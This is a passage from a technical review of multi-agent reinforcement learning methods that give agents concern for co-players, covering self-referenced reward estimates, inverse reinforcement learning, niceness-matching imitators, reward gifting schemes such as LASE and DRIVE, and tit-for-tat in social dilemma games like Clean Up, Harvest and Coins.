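The second step works because each agent's observation is centred on that agent. An apple one square ahead looks the same to every agent, so a model trained on one agent's experience of eating apples also applies to another's.

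An agent that only cleans no longer eats apples, so its model could gradually stop recognising the reward for eating them. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own steps with nonzero rewards and keeps training the model on them. The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns.

The factor w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ), where λ sets how quickly the running total fades, puts the look-ahead on the same scale as that total. Suppose an agent steadily earns 0.1 per step, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975. Its look-ahead, the expected return, is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while its running total settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.975) ≈ 2.9. Multiplying the expected return by w ≈ 0.29 reduces it from 10 to about 2.9, which matches the running total.

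The look-ahead is there because past rewards alone can be misleading. In Clean Up, an agent that has been eating may have a running total of 3 while one that has been cleaning has 0, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. If the critic assigns a value of 4 to the eater's position and 12 to the cleaner's, the totals become about 4.1 and 3.4, and the gap shrinks from 3 to 0.7. If it assigned both positions the same value, the gap would stay at 3, so the correction works only when the critic assigns a higher value to the cleaner's position.

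### Changing the reward or the policy update

Mohamed and colleagues tried using these estimates in two places, the reward and the policy update.

For the policy update, the agent scores how much better things went for each co-player than its own critic expected. At a single step the score is

r̂ + γV(o′) − V(o)

where o and o′ are the co-player's observations before and after its action. The agent also counts the scores of later steps, with less weight the further ahead they are. It does the same for itself, using its true reward, and puts all the scores on a common scale.

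The simplest preference they tested is plain benevolence, which values the co-players' average outcome. In the policy update, each action then has the weight

own score + α × average score of the co-players

Suppose pulling the lever in Escape Room gives the agent a score of −1 and the others an average of +1. A selfish agent becomes less likely to pull it again. With α = 3, the value Mohamed and colleagues selected for five agents, the weight is −1 + 3 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to pull it.

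When inequity aversion is in the reward, being ahead lowers the agent's reward at every step, and a larger lead lowers it more, so the agent can increase its return by letting the others catch up. When inequity aversion is in the policy update, the comparison only determines how much weight each agent's score gets. With two agents and a guilt weight of 0.5, an agent that is ahead gives half the weight to its own score and half to its co-player's, whether it leads by 1 apple or by 100. Its return doesn't fall, so it has no incentive to give up the lead. With five agents, the policy-update version earned 0 in Escape Room and 590 in Clean Up, while inequity aversion in the reward, with the look-ahead, earned 17 and 1,353.

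Benevolence credits an action with whatever good it did for others, which an update can do directly, without such a comparison. An inaccurate estimate distorts both the critic and the policy if it is in the reward, but only the policy if it is in the update. Learning can also be hard to start. In Escape Room, agents that never get through the door have no experience of the reward for doing so, so they cannot recognise when others receive it. Benevolent agents with the estimate in their reward and no look-ahead earned 0. With the estimate in the update, where the critic's valuation of each position also counts, they averaged 15.7.

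Social value orientation, in the form used here, also adds up outcomes, but it gives some of the extra weight to the agent itself. The weight on others in the update is therefore at most tan φ times the agent's own, where the angle φ sets the preference. The selected setting, φ = 60° and α = 5, gives others 1.24 times the agent's own weight, compared with 3 times under benevolence. These agents averaged only 4.7 in Escape Room.

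The update method becomes weaker in larger groups because it averages over all co-players, so in a group of N each one counts for only 1/(N − 1) of the average. In Escape Room, benevolent agents using this method earned 31 out of a possible 45 in groups of ten and nothing in groups of twelve. Agents with inequity aversion in their reward reached the optimum in groups of three to twelve. Both methods require every agent to evaluate every other agent's experience, so the computation grows with the square of the group size.

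Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. They tuned each version separately, so the versions also differ in social weights and sometimes in learning settings. The results show which complete design worked better, but they are only indirect evidence about whether the point of entry was the reason.

### Results in three games

The researchers chose settings using three training runs per candidate, then trained agents with the chosen settings from scratch in eight new runs with different random seeds. They compared these agents with ordinary PPO agents and with agents that received the others' true rewards. The table gives averages over the eight runs, with five agents in Escape Room and Clean Up and seven in Harvest.

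| Agents | Escape Room: total | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Clean Up: Nash welfare | Harvest: total | Harvest: Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (PPO) | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 37 | 211 | 30 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17 | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 657 | 6 |
| Benevolent, self-referenced, in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 214 | 416 | 36 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17 | 964 | 96 | 178 | −1,935 | 0.2 |
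| Inequity-averse, self-referenced, in the reward with look-ahead | 17 | 1,353 | 252 | 270 | 271 | 15 |

In Escape Room, self-referenced agents can reach the best possible total of 17, but only three of the 16 designs that Mohamed and colleagues tried reached at least 90% of the optimum with five agents.

Even in the successful groups, the same three agents lost reward at the lever in every episode, and the same two left through the door. To spread the losses, the researchers gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent that had been ahead. With inequity aversion and this record, even the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode, but the group's total fell to 13.1.

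The lost points come from poor coordination. With the ledger, each agent pulled the lever at the first step with probability of about 0.35. If five agents choose independently, exactly three pull it with probability 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 0.18, which matches what the researchers observed. In a separate test with benevolent agents, replacing the private ledgers with a shared record of true returns made little difference, so the agents apparently needed a way to agree on whose turn it was.

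The earlier Nash welfare example compared two Clean Up groups. Benevolent agents with true rewards left their poorest agent with nothing, while inequity-averse agents with self-referenced estimates shared almost evenly. The groups differed in both preference and information, so the comparison does not show that hiding rewards makes agents fairer. Benevolent agents with self-referenced estimates in their *reward* collected 1,512 apples and also left their poorest agent with nothing. Benevolent agents divided the apples more fairly only when the estimates entered through the policy update.

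With five inequity-averse agents, judging others' welfare from one's own experience seems to work better than using their true rewards. The self-referenced agents collected 1,353 apples, against 964 for the agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem too much better off than the cleaners. However, the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead, and without it the self-referenced agents collected only about half as many apples as they did with it. The look-ahead may therefore explain their advantage with five agents. With three agents, those with true rewards collected more, 820 apples against 664. With seven, the self-referenced agents collected about 1,000 apples with or without the look-ahead, compared with 345 for the agents with true rewards, so the look-ahead can't be the whole explanation.

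Using other agents' true rewards produced more in Harvest, where estimates based on an agent's own experience were weakest. The reward model there relied on image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, not for recognising rewards. It also had to learn the beam's 50-point penalty. Because the model minimises squared error, failing to predict one hit counts 2,500 times as much as failing to predict one apple.

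The extra apples went almost entirely to one agent, which took about 560 of the 657, so Nash welfare was lower than among selfish agents. The self-referenced benevolent agents had a Nash welfare of 36, but control agents that only rescaled their own rewards and ignored everyone else reached 42. A high score in this game is therefore weak evidence of concern for others. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards did worst because they fired at one another, although their results varied greatly between runs.

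### Seeing only part of the map

In these experiments every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window around itself, retuned the agents and trained them for longer. The benevolent agents that used self-reference in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, while the inequity-averse agents, which had shared well before, collected none.

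The reward estimates were not to blame, since their correlation with the true rewards was still 0.98 or higher. The researchers traced the failure to the look-ahead by testing inequity-averse agents with and without it:

| Source of co-players' rewards | Apples with look-ahead | Apples without look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referenced estimates | 0 | 111 |
| True rewards | 0 | 573 |

An agent needs to see only a small part of the map to recognise that a co-player has just eaten an apple. It needs to see much more to judge the co-player's prospects, and the co-player's observation window may show a position whose value the agent has never learned to estimate. The critic then misjudges those prospects, and an inequity-averse agent reacts to a gap in welfare that doesn't exist. Errors in the policy update do less harm because they mostly add noise to the credit for each action.

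In Clean Up, agents did better when their networks could retain information from earlier steps. With this memory, the benevolent self-referenced agents collected 1,725 apples, with a Nash welfare of 224, while the inequity-averse ones recovered only to about 400 apples. Benevolent agents with true rewards and memory collected 2,196, but their poorest agent again ended up with nothing.

Mohamed and colleagues argue that their agents use only information they could have obtained by watching. This is plausible when every agent sees the whole map, because each can work out what its co-players see. It is harder to accept when each agent sees only a window of the map, since during training it still receives its co-players' views, including places it cannot see itself. Robots could learn this way if they shared camera images, but a robot with only its own camera would have to guess what the others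 observe before it could estimate how they were doing.

### When agents value things differently

The estimates match the true rewards only if all the agents earn the same rewards for the same events. To test what happens when they don't, the researchers gave two of the five agents in Clean Up a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1.

Suppose one agent of each kind eats 100 apples. Their returns are 100 and 200, but each agent judges the other's apples by its own standard and sees no inequality. If they eat 134 and 67, their returns are equal, but the agent with 134 believes it is far ahead. If that agent is inequity-averse, it would give up apples even though their returns are already equal.

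This mistake did no visible harm in the experiment. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the return, but the same happened among agents with access to the true rewards. The poorest agent also earned more in the self-referenced groups than in the groups with true rewards. It earned 101 compared with 1 under benevolence, and 224 compared with 117 under inequity aversion.

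This is a mild test of the golden rule's assumption that others want what you want. All the agents still liked apples, and those that could see the difference in value did not act on it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore leave open whether judging others from their own experience would mislead agents that would otherwise have acted on that difference. Their method also doesn't cover agents rewarded for entirely different events. A robot that has never been rewarded for resting would see no value in a cat's nap, however accurate its model of its own rewards.

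### Inferring rewards from behaviour instead

Inverse reinforcement learning can detect when a co-player's rewards differ from the agent's own, because it infers them from the co-player's behaviour. Usually, more than one set of rewards can explain the same behaviour, and this ambiguity is worse with several agents because each one's best action depends on what the others do.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two hunters, who can each pursue a stag or a hare. An observer only ever sees both hunt the stag. The following games both fit that observation, with player 1's payoff first:

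| Moves | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only player 1 hunts stag | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only player 2 hunts stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In both games, neither hunter gains by abandoning the stag while the other pursues it, and an agent can learn only this from the observation. To look after a hunter, the agent also needs to know the other payoffs, because if both hunters go after the hare, the hunter loses 1 point in Game A and 10 in Game B.

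Freihaut and Ramponi propose assuming that players choose somewhat randomly and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. How often a hunter abandons the stag then indicates how much it loses by doing so. This removes some of the ambiguity, but the observer has to see enough mistakes and correctly assume how people or machines make them.

A co-player's own social preference causes a further problem. Someone who opens a door for you may want you to get through, or may simply like opening doors. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Villin and Dimitrakakis try to separate the two. They assume that each agent in a group of n maximises

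Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, the sum runs over the other agents, and λᵢ is its altruism. A spiteful agent has a negative λᵢ.

The distinction between a co-player's intrinsic reward and its total reward matters when an agent adds the reward it infers to its own. Suppose there are two agents and the co-player is fully spiteful (λ = −1), so the co-player's total reward is its intrinsic reward minus the agent's. If the agent infers this total and adds it to its own reward, the agent's reward cancels out and it maximizes only the co-player's intrinsic reward. The agent should add only the co-player's intrinsic reward instead.

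Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer cannot fully recover these intrinsic rewards from watching a single group, even if it already knows everyone's altruism. But if it sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups, it can identify each agent's altruism exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The observer can discard explanations that fit an agent's behaviour with one partner but not with another.

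The practical method first estimates the agents' policies from recordings, then favours rewards under which those policies would be nearly optimal. In randomly generated three-player games, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with recordings of several groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group, where random guessing has an error of 1. Two older methods, which used a single group, had errors of 0.86 and 3.3.

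The researchers also tested what happens when an agent acts on the estimates. In a simulated kitchen, three mildly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. After observing them, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner and set how altruistic it should be towards the remaining chef. With estimates from all three pairings, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. With estimates from one of the older methods, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef, and sometimes made things worse, because the partner lacked a reasonable idea of what the chef wanted.

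These results depend on strong assumptions. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the observed agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, although self-reference is meant to work without that information. They also assume that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. The method used 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each for a kitchen with only 3,420 states. A household robot would have to watch a family for a long time to gather comparable evidence.

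### Choosing between the methods

Self-reference suits agents that earn rewards for the same things, such as a fleet of identical delivery robots. It also works while the co-players are still learning, because being hit by a beam is equally bad for a skilled agent and a clumsy one. Inverse reinforcement learning generally assumes that the co-player's behaviour is close to optimal, so early in training it could infer an unusual preference from behaviour that is merely incompetent.

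Inferring a co-player's rewards from its behaviour is preferable when its preferences are likely to differ from the learner's and it already behaves competently. The learner also needs plenty of recordings of the co-player, preferably with different partners. EMOTE, a method that learns which of a co-player's goals correspond to the learner's own, is a compromise. Senadeera and colleagues argue that using the learner's own values narrows the possible explanations, but they designed and tested EMOTE for co-players with fixed policies.

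Sometimes a co-player's goal cannot be inferred from its behaviour until another agent helps it. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes an agent that can reach an apple only if a helper holds a door open. Until the helper learns to do so, the agent never succeeds, so there is no successful behaviour to show that the apple is its goal. This is one reason the paper does not use inverse reinforcement learning, even for comparison.

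Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper to increase the number of different states that another agent can reach, without estimating that agent's reward, on the theory that more options are useful for most goals. A simpler version measures only how varied the agent's next action is, using its entropy. Four equally likely moves give an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39, while a single forced move gives 0. They found that such helpers could do about as well as helpers trained to cooperate using the other agent's true reward, and sometimes better. They also found cases where offering more choice was not the best way to help.

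## Reciprocity that matches a co-player's conduct by degrees

Once an agent can estimate how its co-players fare, the designer has to decide whether the agent should give weight to their welfare regardless of how they behave. An agent that does so is easy to exploit. In Tennant and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the utilitarian and kindness agents always ended up cooperating with a selfish learner that defected.

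Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, study this problem with agents that predict a partner's next move and then maximise

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. For an agent with λ = 0.5 that expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 2.5. If it expects the partner to defect, cooperating scores 2.5 and defecting scores 1. Cooperating scores higher in both cases, so better predictions cannot protect this agent. A partner with λ = 0 can get 5 points per round while the agent gets 0.

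Albarracin and colleagues found that two agents with strong and similar concern for each other kept cooperating, but when their concern differed greatly, the less empathic agent systematically exploited the other. Agents that planned further ahead cooperated much more with a partner that reciprocated, and slightly less with one they expected to reciprocate only weakly. Reciprocity can thus give a co-player a reason to cooperate that kindness alone does not. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* similarly criticizes Empathic DQN because it restrains the agent that uses it but has no way to regulate a selfish co-player.

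Tit-for-tat copies a co-player's last move, but Clean Up has no such move to copy. Conduct there comes in degrees, since an agent may clean for five steps or for fifty. An agent in such a game needs to measure how considerate its co-player has been so that it can be about as considerate in return.

### Measuring how nice an action was

Eccles and colleagues designed their method around four features that Robert Axelrod had identified in tit-for-tat. Adapted to learning agents, these are:

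- nice: the agent does not behave antisocially at the start of training, so its co-players have a chance to discover cooperation;
- clear: it responds within the same episode, so its co-players can learn from the response;
- provocable: it retaliates against antisocial behaviour;
- forgiving: its memory of bad behaviour fades.

They trained two kinds of agent together. An innovator learns from the environment reward alone, so it is an ordinary selfish learner. An imitator receives the environment reward plus an intrinsic reward for matching the innovator's conduct:

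−(own niceness − innovator's niceness)²

The niceness of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where the state s and action a are the innovator's but the return is the *imitator's*. V is the return the imitator can expect given the innovator's state, and Q is the return it can expect given both the state and the action. If the imitator expects a return of 10, and this falls to 9.4 when the innovator takes an apple from a thinning patch, the action has a niceness of −0.6. The imitator adds up the niceness of all the innovator's actions so far in the episode, giving less weight to older ones.

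A neural network learns Q and V during play from the innovator's states and actions and the imitator's rewards. To score its own conduct, the imitator feeds its own states and actions into the same network. This assumes that the imitator's actions affect the innovator as the same actions by the innovator would affect the imitator, which is close to the golden rule. Empathic DQN and self-referenced agents evaluate how well off a co-player is, but this network evaluates what the co-player did, so an imitator has no reason to retaliate against an innovator that is ahead through luck.

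Eccles and colleagues also tested imitators with a hand-written measure of niceness for each game. In Coins, taking the other player's coin counts as −1 and everything else as 0. In Clean Up, each time a player removes waste counts as 1. In Harvest, eating an apple gets more credit the more apples are nearby, up to three.

### One wrong coin

Suppose that in Coins the innovator took one of the imitator's coins three steps ago, and that the imitator discounts past actions by 0.9 per step. With the hand-written measure, the innovator's niceness is now −0.9³ = −0.729. If the imitator has taken no wrong coins, its own niceness is 0. It can now take one of the innovator's coins or leave it:

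- abstaining costs (0 + 0.729)² = 0.53;
- retaliating once costs (−1 + 0.729)² = 0.07.

The imitator therefore loses less by retaliating. If the innovator had taken no wrong coins, the imitator would lose nothing by abstaining and 1 by taking one. The environment reward always gives the imitator a point for taking a coin, so the intrinsic reward mainly gives it a reason to hold back when the innovator has behaved well.

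This gives the innovator a reason for restraint too. It gains 1 point by taking one of the imitator's coins and loses 2 if the imitator takes one of its coins in return. A theft therefore raises the innovator's expected score only if the chance of provoking an extra theft by the imitator is below one half.

The imitator forgives because the discount makes a theft count for less over time. Retaliation reduces the imitator's penalty only while the innovator's niceness is below −0.5. After one theft, this lasts six steps at a discount of 0.9 and 13 steps at 0.95, the value that Eccles and colleagues used. The formula also discourages feuds. At a discount of 0.9, retaliating after three steps leaves a gap of only 0.27 between the two players' niceness, so if the innovator were another imitator, it would increase its own penalty by striking back.

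However, the intrinsic reward does not favour cooperation. Two agents that steal at the same rate match each other perfectly and receive no penalty. Cooperation has to come from the innovator, as it learns that the imitator's behaviour depends on its own.

### What the innovators learned

In Coins, pairs that included an imitator earned more in total than two selfish agents, and each player took a larger share of its own coins. But these pairs did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of a deep-learning version of tit-for-tat that switches between two separately trained policies. Eccles and colleagues think these abrupt switches give the co-player a clearer signal to learn from.

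The network learned a sensible measure of niceness. Over 100 episodes, it gave an average score of −0.35 for taking a wrong coin and almost exactly 0 for taking one's own coin or no coin. The victim loses 2 points when its coin is taken, but the network also gave negative scores to steps towards the coin, so the imitator's expected return had probably already fallen by the time the innovator reached it.

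Each group in the Clean Up and Harvest experiments had one innovator and four imitators. In Clean Up, these groups cleaned and earned far more than selfish groups, and the learned measure did almost as well as the hand-written one. In a typical episode, the innovator periodically went to the river to clean and several imitators then joined it.

For Harvest, Eccles and colleagues measured sustainability as the average point in the episode at which the agents collected an apple. Collecting at an even rate gives 0.5, while selfish agents scored 0.1 because they stripped the map early. Groups with imitators also depleted the apples faster at first, as they became better at collecting them. Their sustainability and returns later recovered, and did so sooner and further with the hand-written measure of niceness. With the learned measure, the group still came close to exhausting the apples at the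 end of training. Eccles and colleagues suggest that each agent's actions affect the others more when apples are scarce, so the network learns most about niceness when the supply is nearly gone.

Returns could rise without the imitators responding to the innovator, so the researchers tested for a response in Clean Up. They trained another network to predict every agent's actions and used it to estimate how strongly the agents influenced one another. The innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97 with the hand-written measure and 0.35 with the learned one, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents. This is strong evidence of reciprocity for the hand-written measure but modest evidence for the learned one.

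### Copying is not enough

An imitator with the learned measure is also trained, with less weight, to choose actions with about the same probabilities as the innovator. The niceness network learns only from what the innovator does, so it has little basis for scoring actions the innovator rarely takes. The extra training term discourages the imitator from taking those actions.

Eccles and colleagues tested agents in Clean Up with each motive removed in turn. Agents that only copied the innovator's behaviour did no better than selfish agents. This copying takes place over many episodes, so the imitator doesn't react when the innovator slacks in the current episode, and the innovator has no reaction to learn from. Agents that only matched niceness often cooperated, but their results varied more from run to run.

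Trained innovators also soon became more selfish when they continued learning without imitators. A designer who wants lasting cooperation from selfish learners would have to keep some reciprocating agents in the group.

It is unclear how many imitators would be needed. In the five-player games, all four co-players responded to a single selfish agent, which gave that agent unusual influence over the group. One imitator among four selfish agents could withhold much less from them, and it would be harder to define what matching their conduct means if they behaved differently from one another. Eccles and colleagues did not test either case.

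### The need for symmetry

Because the imitator scores itself with a network trained on another player's actions, both players must have the same possible states and actions, the same view of a given situation and the same payoffs. Even Coins did not meet this condition until the researchers swapped the colours in the innovator's view so that both players saw their own coins in the same colour.

Some games can't be adjusted this way. If only one player can open a door, the other has no equivalent action to match. Unequal payoffs are less of an obstacle, but they change what the norm means. Suppose some agents in Harvest earned 0.5 per apple and others 1.5, an asymmetry like those Demir and colleagues study. An imitator would value both players' conduct by its own rewards, so it would tend to match the innovator apple for apple, even though the same apple could be worth three times as much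 to one as to the other.

Later work suggests that reciprocity may not require exact symmetry. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) also evaluate a co-player's position with the agent's own value function, but they require only that both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order.

### Paying off a debt

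Imitators forget a wrong as time passes. The Reciprocators in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* instead keep a running balance that they can settle. The balance rises when the co-player raises the Reciprocator's expected return and falls when the Reciprocator raises the co-player's. At each step the Reciprocator receives an intrinsic reward of

balance × effect of its own action on the co-player's expected return

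Suppose the co-player unexpectedly takes one of the Reciprocator's coins, and the Reciprocator loses 2 points. The balance is now −2. If the Reciprocator takes a coin in return, its effect on the co-player is also −2, so it earns an intrinsic reward of −2 × −2 = 4. The balance returns to −2 + 2 = 0, and further retaliation earns no intrinsic reward. After a favour the balance is positive, so the Reciprocator earns an intrinsic reward for helping.

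In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 per round and the ordinary selfish learner paired with it averaged −1.06, whereas two selfish learners averaged −1.98. In Coins, a selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to take mostly its own coins.

In some Prisoner's Dilemma runs, the Reciprocator and the selfish learner cycled between cooperation and exploitation. A Reciprocator measures the effect of an action by comparing it with what the co-player usually does, so once the selfish learner cooperated predictably, its cooperation no longer counted as a favour. As the intrinsic reward faded, the Reciprocator began to exploit the selfish learner. The selfish learner then defected more often, which made its actions informative again, and the Reciprocator went back to cooperating.

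### Gifts for better conduct than expected

In LASE, the algorithm from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, agents reciprocate with gifts. At every step, each agent can give away part of its reward. The gift is deducted from the giver's reward, so the total stays the same. Each agent then learns from the reward it kept plus what it received.

The share that an agent gives to a co-player depends on how much better the co-player acted than the agent expected:

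share = (Q of what happened − expected Q) / [(N − 1)(highest Q − lowest Q)]

Q is the agent's own expected return, excluding gifts, given everyone's actions. The expected Q averages Q over the co-player's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. The highest and lowest Q come from the co-player's best and worst possible actions. Dividing by N − 1, where N is the number of agents, ensures that no agent gives away more than it has.

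In a two-player example, an agent's Q is 1 if its partner cooperates and −0.2 if the partner defects. The agent estimates that both moves are equally likely, so its expected Q is 0.4. If the partner cooperates, the share is (1 − 0.4)/1.2 = 0.5, and the agent gives away half of its reward. If the partner defects, the formula gives −0.5. LASE replaces negative shares with 0, so the agent gives a defector nothing but doesn't punish it by taking reward away.

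The agent predicts a co-player's action by estimating what the co-player sees and applying a policy trained on the agent's own rewards. This is a learned form of exchanging places. The agent needs to observe the co-player's actions but not the co-player's rewards.

### When cooperation becomes predictable

In the two-player case, the gift for cooperating is 1 − p, where p is the predicted chance of cooperation, so the agent gives nothing to a partner it is certain will cooperate. The LASE paper compares the largest gifts to the particular pleasure people feel when someone they thought unkind helps them. This is odd for a norm of reciprocity, because a co-player receives less as it becomes more reliable.

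In the Prisoner's Dilemma used to test LASE, each agent receives a reward of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1.2 and the cooperator −0.2. Suppose two LASE agents each cooperate with probability p and predict each other correctly.

- If the partner cooperates, an agent that cooperates keeps p and receives 1 − p, for a total of 1. An agent that defects keeps only 1.2p, because it gives away the rest.
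- If the partner defects, an agent that cooperates gets −0.2 plus a gift of 1.2(1 − p), or 1 − 1.2p in total. An agent that defects gets 0.

In both cases, cooperating is better than defecting by 1 − 1.2p:

| Chance of cooperation | Gift for cooperating, as a share of reward | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Gifts thus draw the agents out of mutual defection, but the incentive disappears before they cooperate fully. With full cooperation there are no gifts, and the original temptation to defect returns. On this calculation the agents should settle at about 83% cooperation, but in the experiment they reached about 93%. The difference may have arisen because each agent slightly underestimated how often the other cooperated and so gave larger gifts.

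Another experiment also suggests that LASE relies on imperfect predictions. One LASE agent played four-player Clean Up with three programmed agents. One always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. LASE gave the largest share to the cleaner and the smallest to the apple-seeker. That order is desirable, but an agent that always cleans is perfectly predictable, so with accurate predictions it should have received almost nothing. LASE predicts others' actions with a policy trained to collect rewards for itself, which probably keeps underestimating how likely the cleaner is to clean.

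When LASE agents played with one another in Clean Up, they gave away an average share of 0.35. This fell to 0.29 when the experimenters let the predictor use the co-players' real observations, and rose to 0.46 when the agents made no predictions and treated every action as equally likely. Without prediction, agents earned only slightly less overall and would still reward a reliable partner, but they divided the gains in Clean Up less equally, with an equality score of 0.69 against 0.80, where 1 means equal shares.

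The imitators in Eccles and colleagues' work are less vulnerable to this problem, although their niceness score also depends on expectations. An innovator that always steals would score about 0, because V already includes the expected effect of the thefts. But an imitator that never steals would score above 0 by the same measure, so it still has a difference to reduce. However, the network must then estimate scores for actions that the innovator has never taken.

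### LASE among selfish learners

LASE's designers also trained one LASE agent with three selfish learners in Clean Up, a game in which four selfish learners earn almost nothing. With the LASE agent's gifts, one of the three learned to clean, and the LASE agent and the other two collected apples. For comparison, the designers replaced the LASE agent with one that maximised the group's total reward. The group earned about as much, but this agent did all the cleaning and received no apples.

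LASE therefore protected itself by giving another agent reward for cleaning. The other two selfish learners still benefited from cleaning that they didn't do. The arrangement also requires the recipient to treat a gift as reward. The experimenters can guarantee this in a simulation by adding the gift to the number the recipient learns from, but outside a simulation, the agents would need something like money that they all value. The designers leave open what would happen if agents could refuse gifts.

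When all four agents used LASE, one of them did all the cleaning and received the most gifts, which narrowed the gap between it and the agents that ate the apples. Agents trained on the group's total reward collected more, but two of the four got nothing, and the group's equality score was 0.50. Selfish agents had an equality score of 0.82, slightly above LASE's 0.80, because they all had almost nothing. In a larger version with eight agents, LASE groups earned 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse agents and 0.1 for selfish ones.

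LASE did well in easier dilemmas too. In one game, clearing a snowdrift gave each of four agents 6 points but took 4 from the agent that cleared it. LASE agents cleared almost all six drifts and together earned nearly the maximum of 120 points. But with eight agents and more snow, their lead over inequity-averse agents was small, at 233 points to 228.

### Gifts that adjust to the size of the rewards

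Many gifting methods transfer a fixed amount of reward, which stops working if the environment's rewards change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE, a method that avoids this problem by having agents exchange the difference between their rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent.

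In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection −2, lone defection 0 and being exploited −3. If one player keeps exploiting the other, it reports 0 and receives the reply −3 − 0 = −3. The two players' payoffs are then swapped, leaving the exploiter with −3 and its victim with 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, because it yields −1 instead of −3 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −2 against a defector. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change this ranking.

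Altmann and colleagues tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and Harvest, rescaling the rewards during training. DRIVE agents kept cooperating, apart from brief lapses when one rescaling schedule reduced the rewards to almost nothing. Inequity aversion, a fixed-payment method and the learned incentives of Yang and colleagues often failed, although each worked in some games.

DRIVE requires more trust than the other methods in this section. Agents have to report their rewards truthfully, and a false reply can penalize an agent that has done nothing wrong. The exploiter must also subtract the penalty from its own reward before it learns. A group whose designers all adopt the protocol can meet these conditions, but a selfish newcomer could ignore the penalty. An imitator, by contrast, retaliates within the game, so the newcomer loses its coins whether or not it has agreed to any rules.

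## Reciprocity that switches between cooperating and punishing

An approach older than matching by degrees gives the agent only two behaviors, one cooperative and one not, and a rule for switching between them. The simplest case is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the co-player's last move.

### What made tit-for-tat successful

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Entrants submitted programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players get 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod attributes tit-for-tat's success to its being nice, clear, provocable and forgiving, the four properties on which Eccles and colleagues modelled their imitators. Tit-for-tat is strictly provocable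 and forgiving, since it answers a defection on the next move and cooperates again after a single cooperative move by the co-player.

Axelrod had expected players to do better if they were slow to retaliate. He changed his mind after the tournaments, because a player that defects several times without being punished may learn that defecting works. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, since it never defects more often than the partner does. It wins tournaments by getting others to cooperate, while more aggressive programs lower one another's scores.

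Tit-for-tat's victory in Axelrod's second tournament depended partly on which programs it played against. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant of it won 31%. The 63 programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, partly because many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with it. In a larger field of 272 strategies, the best original entry came 16th. Researchers had trained most of the higher-ranked strategies by machine, and these cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents.

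A tournament ranks strategies by their own payoffs. A designer who wants a moral prior also cares how the co-player fares, so exploiting weak opponents is a fault. Tit-for-tat is attractive, whether or not it wins, because it makes cooperation the co-player's best choice.

### A ledger of the partner's gains

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) extends tit-for-tat to games such as Coins, where no single move counts as cooperating. Its agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), can practise the game in advance but plays it only once with an unknown partner.

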